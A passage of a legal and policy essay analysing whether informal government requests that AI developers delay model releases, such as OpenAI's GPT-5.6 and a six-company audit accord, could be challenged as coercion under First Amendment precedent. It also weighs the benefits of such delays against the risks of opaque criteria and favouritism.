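On the GPT-5.6 request, the factor of power favours a claim of coercion. The Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a rival's product off the market in an afternoon, and OpenAI's executives almost certainly knew this. The BIS chief came close to stating a consequence in July, when he spoke to Congress about the tools at the government's disposal. But he did so after GPT-5.6's release, so his remark would count for more in a dispute over a later model.

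OpenAI may also have wanted to cooperate. In August 2024, long before anyone used export law against a chatbot, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government test major models before release. A staggered release also has commercial advantages, because partners find faults before millions of people do. No lawsuit has brought out what officials said to OpenAI, so it is impossible to tell whether they persuaded the company or threatened it. A judge would want to see those messages before deciding.

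A developer would also have to show that the request burdened its speech. *Vullo* helps because the Court rejected the argument that pressure on business relationships cannot suppress expression. Lin quoted that passage against the Department of War. But delaying a commercial service by a few weeks is very different from the list of forbidden books in *Bantam Books*. A request to withhold open weights would be much closer to that case if a court accepted that weights are speech. The accord is even harder to challenge on this ground because hiring an auditor is conduct, and there is no public evidence that officials threatened any of the six companies into signing.

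The greater obstacle is finding a plaintiff. Anthropic went to court within a week of the formal designation in March, when it stood to lose billions, but it negotiated over the export order in June. A company that expects to need government licences, contracts and goodwill will seldom sue over a polite request. Its customers probably cannot sue in its place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose posts had been removed by social media companies could not sue officials for contacting those companies, because they had not shown that official pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, caused the removals. OpenAI's customers would face the same difficulty in proving causation.

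### Whether informal arrangements are worth having

Speed is the best argument for private delays. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 within weeks of the June executive order, whereas Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier safety. Even a short delay can leave enough time to fix the software flaws that a new model can find. A private delay also avoids the dispute over prior restraint that a compulsory hold would start.

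They can also bring together what the government and the developer each know. The government has secret intelligence about attackers, and its testers can compare models from competing companies. The developer knows how it trained the model and which safeguards it can change. Two weeks of joint testing before Fable 5's release might have settled the June dispute over whether weaker models could find the same flaws.

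Most objections concern what happens when the two sides disagree. Commerce published no criteria when it withdrew the June controls, so a developer cannot know which test results will lead to a request for delay or when the delay will end. No statute requires officials to give reasons, and a company that has agreed to wait has no official decision to challenge. Officials could ask one company to hold back a model and let a competitor release a similar one.

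The risk of favouritism is more than theoretical after the events of February. Hegseth had promised his Department "a better and more patriotic service" in place of Claude, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. This does not prove that politics affected any safety review, but it gives a company asked to delay a release reason to wonder whether the request depends on its model or on its relations with the administration. Written requests, published criteria and a fixed maximum delay would lessen that doubt. They would also help the government if a company later claimed coercion, because a judge could see that officials had applied the same test to everyone.

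Such promises bind a company only as long as it wants to keep them. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a business that deceives its customers, so a signatory that advertised an audit it never commissioned would be taking a risk. But a company can escape that risk by announcing that it has changed its policy. Earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to the Center for AI Safety, which has since criticised the company sharply.

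Companies outside the six-member accord, including Microsoft, Amazon, all Chinese developers and all small start-ups, have promised nothing. Open-weight developers also have less reason to agree to a delay than OpenAI had. Officials could have sent OpenAI an export letter if it refused, but that threat is much weaker against weights that anyone may download. Review before publication would be most valuable for open-weight models, but officials have the least leverage over their developers.
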